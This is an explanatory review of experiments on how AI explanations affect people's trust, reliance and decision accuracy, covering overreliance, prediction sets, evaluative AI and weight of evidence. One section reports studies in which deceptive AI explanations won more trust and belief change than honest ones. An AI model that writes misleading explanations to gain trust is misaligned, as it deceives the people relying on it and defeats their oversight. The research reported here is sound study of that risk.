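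Shymanski and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether satisfaction with an explanation reflects what people learn from it. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which each of several fictitious Americans should claim Social Security, the US public pension, to collect the largest total payout. In ten practice rounds, everyone saw the best age after answering. One group saw only that, a second also read an empty explanation, and a third also read an explanation of why that age was best. Everyone then completed ten test rounds with no explanations and a bonus for accuracy.

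People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than those who had read empty ones, and they earned larger bonuses than both other groups. Their average error was also lower than that of the group without explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Participants rated the empty and useful explanations as equally satisfying, which shows that a satisfaction survey can fail to distinguish explanations that teach something from those that don't. The experiment provides little evidence about reliance, because nobody received advice in the test rounds.

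### From a reason to an impression of competence

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) offers some evidence that people's opinion of an explanation affects their opinion of the system behind it, though the two can differ. Participants worked on tasks involving Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next when every trial is costly. Adding an explanation raised their ratings of the system's reliability and competence, and their total trust score rose whether the explanation consisted of rules, a picture or prose. Scores for familiarity and propensity to trust also rose, although these concern a person's past experience and general disposition, which an explanation should not change. Participants may have formed a better overall impression and marked everything higher, or they may have grown used to the system.

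A person might infer from an AI's explanation that the AI is competent at the task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud as they judged whether plates of food were high in fat, with help from a simulated AI. Some of its explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised. One participant reasoned that if it had correctly identified a steak, then "the AI knows more about steak fat than I do". But the list was evidence only that the AI could recognise a steak in a photograph, which is a different skill from estimating how much fat the steak contains.

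Fluent prose may encourage the same leap. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The judges were language models standing in for human readers, so the results are at most a hint about people. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The researchers did find a rise in confidence, which they attributed to the presence of text rather than its content after a comparison with empty text. But in the task of estimating how wrong each forecast was, most of the rise came before the judges saw the written explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they received feature attributions and the model's error statistics, and then to 3.92 when they also received the explanation, a step that was not statistically significant.

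An explanation can also lower trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that adding an explanation lowered trust in a highly accurate classifier and did not change trust in a very inaccurate one. The accurate classifier relied on statistical associations, so its explanations may have disappointed users who expected it to reason as a person would. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that people tended to trust a language model's answer whatever type of explanation came with it. When they could compare several answers, they trusted those with explanations more, but false explanations lowered their trust. This fits Langer's proposal, since comparing answers can prompt people to pay attention to the content of a reason.

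### Following right and wrong advice alike

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 judgements each. Half judged whether students would pass a course, and half judged whether adults in US census data earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which was right in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. A quarter saw nothing else. The others also read an explanation that the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each judgement, participants learned whether they had been right.

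The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ measurably between the four groups. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level for the prediction alone. The moderately persuasive ones came close, but reliance declined with the extremely persuasive ones. Participants who saw these also took much longer to decide, perhaps because the exaggerated language made them wary.

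In an unplanned, exploratory comparison, the researchers found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. That could help explain why accuracy stayed flat. But with a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, reliance on wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right ones for accuracy to stay the same. The sample may also have been too small to detect a gain of a point or two.

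In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment on advice drawn from several kinds of data, 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system assessed each car from its photographs and specifications and gave one overall recommendation, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only this recommendation. Others also saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or explanations in ordinary language, or both. The rates below were calculated from the published outcomes.

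| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Participants in the last group followed right advice about ten percentage points more often than those in the first, and wrong advice about eight points more often. They were barely better at telling right advice from wrong, but their accuracy was five points higher because three in four recommendations were right. The evidence is weaker for wrong advice, where the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). The experiment included only a third as many wrong recommendations as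 right ones, so a change in how often people followed them was harder to detect.

Showing participants the separate verdicts changed what they did when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when the verdicts conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised how often participants followed right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but lowered how often they rejected wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Agreement was no evidence that a recommendation was correct, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the system was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model.

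### Stated trust and actual reliance

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Trust is the Same* that how much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to what they do. About 300 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged which students were likely to drop out. A simulated AI system made a prediction for each of 15 students and was wrong about four. Half the participants also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction, and half had to give their own answer before seeing the prediction.

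The correlation between reported trust and how often people agreed with the system was 0.25, which means that trust is associated with about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement. Some people agree with a system because they had the same idea, which could weaken the correlation. But it was also 0.25 when the researchers looked only at whether people changed their minds after the system disagreed with them. Fifteen decisions per person give a noisy measure of reliance, so the true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, though still too weak for a questionnaire to replace measuring behaviour.

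Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions. Their effect on reported trust depended on whether people gave their own answer before seeing the prediction. Among those who did, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction straight away, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Answering first also led people to accept more wrong predictions, whereas a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and two colleagues found that it reduced overreliance. This disagreement is another problem for measures that require a first answer, such as Schemmer and colleagues'.

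The study of fat in meals had already found a sharper conflict between preference and performance. Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and a set of four similar plates of food. They first tested both on a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real decision. In this task, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content along with the explanation and predicted the AI's answer. Participants trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and most said they would rather work with that version.

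A further 102 people did the actual task of judging the fat content themselves, some of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations. These participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer more often with the similar plates. The results of the exercise therefore didn't predict which explanation people would like in the actual task, and the one they liked was not the one that better helped them catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that differences in effort explain both results. People who must predict an AI's answer have to study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. They may even think the AI is more competent because its explanation looks harder.

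In this study, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions overall than people who saw only the recommendations. The recommendations-only group had just 19 people, but the researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiments.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A doctor who is unsure about a nodule can say so and order another scan. Advice from an AI system, even without an explanation, may make people less willing to leave a question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that the language model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not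 count as sensible delegation.

In the first experiment, people without access to the model left 36 per cent of the questions unanswered, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the experiment that asked about confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy and had nothing at stake, people without the model answered 27.5 per cent of all questions correctly, and people with it only 9.2 per cent. People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so it must have led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

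The researchers then paid participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. Study 3 reminded people of this before every question, and those with access to the model consulted it less often and left 8 per cent of questions unanswered instead of 2 per cent. People who faced the same payments without the model left 41 per cent unanswered. The reported averages imply that people with the model lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared automatically.

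These experiments studied brief advice from a model rather than explanations. They suggest that an answer alone can produce much of the confidence that an explanation might add to. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. Doing so would be less harmful in that case.

### Explanations designed to mislead

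If an explanation can raise trust without informing people, someone can use it to do so. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed people the same biased model with different explanations. According to Buçinca and colleagues, participants trusted it almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. The result also favours honest explanations, because the truthful ones made people less likely to trust a bad model, as explanations meant to support decisions should.

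*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024; final version 2025), by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, extended the question to misinformation. Deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. Marusich and colleagues summarise the work as showing that deceptive explanations can also be more persuasive than no explanation. One plausible reason is that an honest explanation has to stick to the evidence, even when it is weak or hard to follow.

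Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured how much people still trust a wrong answer when it comes with a persuasive explanation. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, along with an AI system's answer and an explanation. The answer was wrong in 30 cases. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on. In about 65 per cent of cases they named the explanation, and in those cases average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

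That near-equality arises partly from how the researchers divided the answers. A participant who knew an answer was wrong would probably have said she relied on her own knowledge, so her rating would be excluded from the comparison. Among ratings that people attributed to their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Every answer also came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one.

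How much people trusted wrong answers depended on the question. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, so people noticed that something was wrong. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The same was true in biology, medicine and health, where trust averaged 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones. But in mathematics, law and politics, people trusted wrong answers considerably less. The explanations thus seem to have made wrong answers most convincing where participants were least able to check them and most needed help.

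### The case for comfort

People who trust a good system too little also make mistakes, and a reassuring explanation can prevent some of them. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion in cases where averaging the two opinions would be more accurate. Participants in the film experiments deferred far more, perhaps because many had little idea of the answer to begin with and so had no opinion of their own to keep.

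The used-car experiment shows how much underreliance can reduce accuracy. Participants overrode the AI system in 30.5 per cent of all cases. They rejected right advice in 20.8 per cent and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so they spoiled more than twice as many answers as they corrected. Even the group that followed the advice most often was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, and it would have reached 75 per cent by agreeing with everything. If correct price judgements were all that mattered, there would have been good reason to make participants more comfortable with the system. The richer displays did so, and accuracy rose.

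The same logic applies whenever the system is more accurate than the person. If doctors ignore a strong diagnostic system, their hospital might save lives by adding explanations that do nothing but reassure them.

But reassurance also makes a doctor more likely to follow the system for patients it handles badly, such as those with a rare disease, when hesitation could have protected them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* therefore advises designers to encourage adherence only where the system is more reliable than its users, which requires measuring the reliability of both.

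Once somebody has measured how accurate the AI system and doctors are, the hospital can tell a doctor how often each is right for patients like hers, instead of offering empty reassurance. If the system is more accurate, she has a sound reason to defer to it more often. If its accuracy later falls, updated figures will weaken that reason, but a fluent sentence about elevated risk would read the same as before.

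## Explanations that let people compare alternatives

When a system recommends a biopsy, the doctor still has to decide whether a biopsy is better than the alternatives. Some designs help her by comparing the recommended option with one alternative, or the patient with a slightly different patient. Others list every answer that remains plausible. The most thorough designs present evidence for and against each option, and may not recommend any.

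### One rival or one change

A contrastive explanation is usually short, because many facts stop mattering once the doctor has named the alternative to a biopsy. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, demonstrates this with a software agent, a program that pursues goals, that fetches coffee. A full explanation of why it picked up its own staff card contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee. An explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two reasons, that it had a card and that it ranks using its own above borrowing one.

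What a contrastive explanation leaves out also depends on which alternative it uses for comparison. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, so it omitted the fact that the pancake was ready for flipping. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suspects that tossing was not the alternative they had in mind. Reasons for preferring a biopsy to a repeat CT would likewise not help a doctor who is considering a third option, such as a different kind of scan. She would also see only reasons that favour the biopsy, and none for waiting.

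Winikoff asked 104 people to rate their trust in the pancake robot and in a search-and-rescue drone after reading full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust in the robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and the gap was the same for the drone. But neither kind raised trust measurably above its level with no explanation. Participants had no decisions to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would have helped anyone choose.

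A counterfactual explanation compares the patient with an altered version of himself. In the first biopsy case, it shows the doctor that the recommendation depends on the nodule's growth, which she can check. But many other changes might also have lowered the score, and the screen shows only a few. She learns how the system would respond to a change, but not whether growth deserves so much weight or whether waiting is a good idea.

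Lawyers are interested in counterfactuals as a way to meet a duty to explain, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, asked 559 people to estimate how likely real defendants in the United States were to commit another crime before trial. Each participant judged 30 defendants on a scale from 0 to 10. One group saw only a profile of the defendant, and a second also saw a model's risk score. Four more groups saw the profile, the score and an explanation, either a feature attribution or a set of three counterfactuals. Each counterfactual was an altered profile that would have moved the defendant across the line between high and lower risk. The "diverse" version could change any of the model's six inputs, while the "selective" version could change only age, prior convictions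 and the degree of the charge.

The researchers calculated how much each display closed the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model. The score without an explanation closed 56 per cent of the gap. Diverse counterfactuals closed 45 per cent, selective ones 38 per cent, and the two kinds of feature attribution 54 and 47 per cent. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over the score alone, and every group was less accurate than the model.

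Diverse counterfactuals were the only explanation that helped when the model was wrong. They may have helped people recover from the model's errors, as a doctor would need to, or may only have made people discount the score. Discounting would also lead to more mistakes when the model was right, which fits the group's lower overall gain. However, this was the only group whose ratings of the model's accuracy tracked the accuracy they had experienced, which suggests some discernment. With so many comparisons, either result could be due to chance.

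Participants also had complaints. One said that the counterfactuals showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another stopped reading them because they involved extreme differences in age or very large numbers of convictions. A program had generated the altered profiles at random within broad limits, and comparing the defendant with someone so different was of little use to participants.

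### Lists of plausible answers

A prediction set lists all the answers that remain plausible at an error rate fixed in advance. For a skin lesion that is easy to diagnose, the list might contain only a harmless mole, while for a harder one it might contain a mole, a melanoma and a third diagnosis. The doctor can compare the answers on the list, and its length gives her an idea of how uncertain the system is.

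Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists. Suppose a hospital wants the true diagnosis to appear on the list for at least 90 per cent of patients. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and looks up the probability that the system gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. If the tenth-lowest of these probabilities is 8 per cent, the list for every new patient contains each diagnosis to which the system gives a probability of at least 8 per cent. If new patients come from the same population as the old ones, the list will include the true diagnosis for at least 90 per cent of them on average. However, a system may reach this average by covering nearly all patients with common diseases and only half of those with a rare one.

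Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested these lists in a preregistered randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Participants who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw fixed-length lists with the same guaranteed coverage. Both groups saw alternatives, so the benefit must have come from letting the length vary, which shortens the list in easy cases and shows people which cases are hard. The comparison doesn't show whether a list is better than a single answer with a well-calibrated probability. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), researchers still lack a clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

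The same paper argues that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. In the doctor's case, with a cut-off of 8 per cent, the list contains both "cancer" and "harmless" whenever the system puts the probability of cancer between 8 and 92 per cent. If she would order a biopsy only above 50 per cent, she cannot tell from the list whether the patient is above her threshold. She might treat the two answers as equally likely, pick the one she already favoured, or guard against the worse one. These rules can lead to different decisions, and the list gives her no basis for choosing between them. It also omits the evidence for each answer.

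### Bluster and Prudence

The best-known argument for showing people evidence about each option comes from Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*. He asks readers to imagine two friends, both with a record of excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision he thinks is right, even when he is unsure, and then tells you why. Prudence hardly ever gives an opinion. She asks what you are proposing and gives evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise until you decide. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, more than 100 people chose Prudence and three chose Bluster.

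Miller argues that most AI decision support resembles Bluster because it gives a recommendation and justifies it. If the doctor disagrees and finds the reasons unconvincing, she gets little further help, because even a contrastive explanation only covers why the other options are worse. Miller attributes both overreliance and underreliance to people fixating on one hypothesis, looking for evidence about it and neglecting the others. A recommendation encourages this fixation and also takes away the doctor's choice of which option to examine.

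His second argument, about how people reason, draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of abduction, in which a person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, and weighs them against the evidence until one fits best. Research by Gary Klein and colleagues describes a similar process in expert decision-makers, who use intuition to reach a few likely options and then test them one at a time. For a doctor, the puzzle is the patient's nodule. When a system gives a diagnosis and explains it, a second puzzle is why it gave that diagnosis. Miller thinks explainable AI has concentrated on the second puzzle, although the first is the one the doctor has to solve.

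Miller's alternative is evaluative AI. The system may narrow down the options, but the doctor chooses which to explore, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. His example is a display for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, one of the three, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma. But she may never open the four diagnoses that the system did not highlight, so she could still miss an error in how it narrowed the options.

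Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in support. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. This supports showing a doctor the evidence against the diagnosis she favours more strongly than it supports showing her everything about every possible diagnosis.

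He proposes six criteria for good decision support. A tool should help people find and narrow down the options, identify what could happen under each, judge which outcomes are most likely, see how the outcomes would affect everyone concerned, make trade-offs between options, and understand how the tool works and when it fails. He rates five approaches against these criteria. In the table, "partly" generally means that the approach gives this help only for the recommended option.

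| | Options | Outcomes | Likelihood | Values | Trade-offs | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | no | partly | partly | no | no | no |
| Recommendation with explanation | no | partly | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Simple, interpretable model | no | partly | partly | no | no | yes |
| Cognitive forcing, such as delaying the recommendation | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | yes |
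| Evaluative AI | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

These ratings are based on Miller's descriptions of the approaches, not on experiments, and he designed evaluative AI with the criteria in mind. Still, all five approaches get a no in one column, because none helps the doctor and her patient decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. The doctor's threshold depends on that judgment.

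Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. When the stakes are low, time is short or a system has to make decisions on a large scale, Bluster may be more useful. People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence. Miller answers that they will engage more if they control the process and it matches how they already think. This is a reasonable hope, but he has not shown it. He also concedes that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He expects experiments to show that people choose the less demanding tool and make worse decisions with it, which is in tension with the show of hands for Prudence.

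### Adding up the evidence

To show evidence for and against an option, a system needs a measure of how strongly each finding counts. Several researchers have adopted the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950 onwards. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is

log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)].

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without flu. A fever therefore doubles the odds of flu, and its weight is log 2.

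Weights are useful because they add up. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the log odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recounts Good's proof that, apart from a constant factor, weight of evidence is the only measure that meets three conditions: it depends only on the two probabilities in the fraction, it determines the final probability when combined with the prior one, and it adds up across pieces of evidence.

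Suppose the doctor sees another patient with a lung nodule, whose poor lung condition makes a biopsy riskier. They agree to do one only if the probability of cancer exceeds 50 per cent. Among patients like him, one nodule in five is cancerous, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The system reports that the nodule has grown, which is six times as common in cancers as in harmless nodules, and that it has a smooth edge, which is half as common in cancers. With logarithms to base 2, each unit of weight doubles or halves the odds.

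| | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Running total | Odds of cancer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the findings | | | −2.00 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The nodule has grown | 6 | +2.58 | +0.58 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The edge is smooth | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.42 | 0.75 | 43% |

The probability is 43 per cent, because 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.43. That is below the threshold, so a system that gave only a recommendation would suggest a repeat scan. The doctor can see from the weights that the smooth edge alone keeps the probability below 50 per cent. Without it, the probability would be 60 per cent and she would order the biopsy. If the growth were a mistake instead, the probability would fall to 11 per cent and the decision would stay the same. She should therefore recheck the edge first, even though growth is the stronger piece of evidence. A contrastive explanation of why the system favoured a repeat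 scan could also have mentioned the edge but left out the growth, and then she wouldn't have known how close the decision was.

The sum is correct only if each weight accounts for the findings already counted. Suppose that among nodules that have grown, a smooth edge is just as common in cancers as in harmless ones. Once the doctor knows about the growth, the edge adds no information, so its weight should be zero and the probability is 60 per cent. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a version of the formula that calculates each weight conditional on the earlier findings. A simpler system that treats findings as independent would present its weights in the same way, but they would lead her to the wrong choice.

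The doctor also has to start from the right prior odds. If only one nodule in a hundred were cancerous, the same two findings would bring the probability to about 3 per cent instead of 43. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues see an advantage in how weights keep the prior separate from the evidence, because people, including experts, tend to neglect base rates. They gave a tool based on the method to ten people who work with machine learning. Most could use it to answer questions, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, so doctors may well need a tutorial too.

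### Trying the weights on house prices

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported the first controlled comparison of this design with more familiar ones, in two experiments. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. They all saw six facts about the house, such as its age, location and construction quality. One group also saw the system's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction. A third saw the weights for all three price ranges and no prediction, as in evaluative AI.

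The third group made more accurate decisions than either of the others. Compared with the group that saw the recommendation, it relied less on wrong predictions but rejected slightly more correct ones. It rejected significantly fewer correct predictions than the second group. Neither the second nor the third group saw the prediction, so this advantage came from the evidence about the other price ranges. This is the most direct support so far for letting people compare all the options.

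Hiding the prediction may have mattered less than it seems, because participants could usually have worked out the recommendation by adding up the weights. The researchers had balanced the data so that the three price ranges were equally common, and in that case the model would predict the range with the highest total weight. The system also treated the six facts as independent, although the age of a house and the quality of its construction are probably related.

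Participants in the third group relied more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge than the other groups. That is probably good for a member of the public pricing houses from a list of facts, but it could be a drawback for a doctor who has examined the patient. Le and colleagues propose letting experts adjust how much each finding counts. In their example, a clinician notices that dense hair in a skin image has a high weight, knows it is irrelevant, and sets its weight to zero.

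*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same design to images, where the evidence has to be features a person can recognise instead of columns in a table. Its software tool breaks an image into these features and shows how each counts for or against several skin cancer diagnoses.

### Evidence that users can dispute

A list of weights cannot represent evidence about whether other evidence is reliable. In the biopsy example at the start of this account, the doctor discovered that the earlier measurement was of a different nodule. That discovery undermines the finding that the nodule had grown, but it is not itself evidence for or against cancer.

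*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing such relations as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. In its medical illustration, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. Each argument and each link has an initial weight between 0 and 1. A program calculates the final strength of each argument from the arguments that support or attack it, then ranks the options. With one set of weights, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. A doctor who disagreed could change a weight or add an argument, such as "this measurement is from the wrong nodule", and the program would recalculate the ranking.

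Yin and colleagues also set out principles that a ranking should satisfy. For example, new evidence in favour of an option should never lower its rank, and two options with identical evidence should rank equally. Several existing methods satisfy both of these principles, but it is unknown whether any of them keeps the ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly.

The paper argues for a position and includes no test with users. The strengths also lack the clear meaning of a probability, so a doctor cannot compare a strength of 0.40 with her threshold of 50 per cent. In 2023 Miller warned that showing people the probability of each option might cause them to fixate on the likeliest, much as a recommendation does. A ranked list seems open to the same worry because it puts one option at the top.

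### What a recommendation does to the standard of evidence

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect of recommendations that accuracy does not reveal. They used signal detection theory, which describes a yes-or-no judgement with two numbers. The hit rate *H* is how often a person says yes when the right answer is yes, and the false alarm rate *F* is how often she says yes when the right answer is no. A function *Z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that a rate of 50 per cent becomes 0 and a rate of 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then

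sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity is how well she tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion is how much evidence she demands before she says yes. A positive criterion means she is strict, and a negative one means she is lenient.

Consider two doctors who each see 100 patients with cancer and 100 without. The lenient doctor orders biopsies for 93 of the patients with cancer and 31 of the others. The strict one orders them for 69 and 7. Both have a sensitivity of 2 and are right 81 per cent of the time, but the lenient doctor's criterion is −0.5 and the strict one's is +0.5. The lenient doctor misses 7 cancers and the strict one misses 31.

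Benk and Miller gave 290 participants 20 puzzles each. Each puzzle had 16 words, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present among them. The AI help was simulated from answers by the language model GPT-4 and was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions. The shift in criterion is relative to the group without help, and a negative number means people required less evidence.

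| Condition | Shift in criterion |
|---|---|
| No AI help | (baseline) |
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the conditions. But all three groups that saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without help. The shift was largest when the recommendation included an explanation, which fits the evidence that explanations can make people more comfortable agreeing. Tools for exploring alternatives did not cancel this shift when a recommendation was also on the screen. In two of the recommendation groups, people became more lenient between the practice rounds and the test rounds.

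The last group's shift of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.21 and +0.03. That range includes the estimate for a plain recommendation, which makes the difference between those two groups less certain than the difference between the last group and the group that saw explanations. Each person also completed only 20 puzzles, which is few for estimating a criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but their criterion was no different. But the participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, and a forensic analyst or a doctor might respond differently.

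### Is it worth the time?

Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. They were not measurably more accurate. A manager choosing between the two systems might reasonably pick the faster one. Benk and Miller open their paper with two analysts searching thousands of digital files for evidence of a crime. An extra 19.6 seconds per file would add 27 hours to a search of 5,000 files.

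They reply that equal accuracy can conceal different mistakes. In a criminal investigation, an analyst who requires less evidence will accuse more innocent people, even if he also misses fewer guilty ones. This is a good reason to measure the criterion, but it doesn't show that a stricter criterion is better. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the errors of the lenient doctor above do 7 × 9 + 31 = 94 units of harm, and those of the strict one do 31 × 9 + 7 = 286. A hospital that weighs errors this way should welcome a display that makes its strict doctors more lenient.

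The participants may have been in a similar position. In Benk and Miller's model, the criterion without AI help is 1.16, which is very strict. If that is typical of the participants, recommendations moved them towards an even balance between the two kinds of error.

The only part of the reply that still holds is that nobody chose the shift. A hospital that wants more biopsies can lower its threshold, tell its doctors why, and check the results. If a screen's layout makes doctors more lenient, the hospital may not notice, and another layout could move them by a different amount. Avoiding that is worth 20 seconds for a decision like a biopsy, where either choice can harm the patient. It may not be worth the time for the thousands of files, especially if the recommendations are much more accurate than the analysts. In that case, withholding a recommendation also loses the easy gain from following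 it, and the house-price experiments suggest that people would reject some right answers as a result.

### Replaying the evidence in a clinic

Most of these experiments involve members of the public and invented stakes. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) instead followed a development team and three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital for 18 months. The team's system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Clinicians usually judge this risk by watching the child, and one described that judgment as a gut feeling.

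The developers assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked. They asked what explanations would help, but the clinicians could not say. So the developers began showing them only the risk score for each child, after the clinicians had made their own decision about further care. The second infant had slightly worried the clinicians, but the score was only 1 per cent. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

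The team responded with a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of the video. For the third infant, the overall score was 8 per cent, and the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and decided it was probably a coincidence because no other signs accompanied it. Within minutes, they had found the likely reason for the score and rejected it, without learning how the model worked internally.

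Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph through the idea of evaluative AI. The graph is only a partial example, since the system still produced a single score and the graph did not present evidence against cerebral palsy or for any other condition. But the clinicians formed their own view first and could compare it with the system's at the key moments. They had to replay only a short piece of video, so the comparison took little time.

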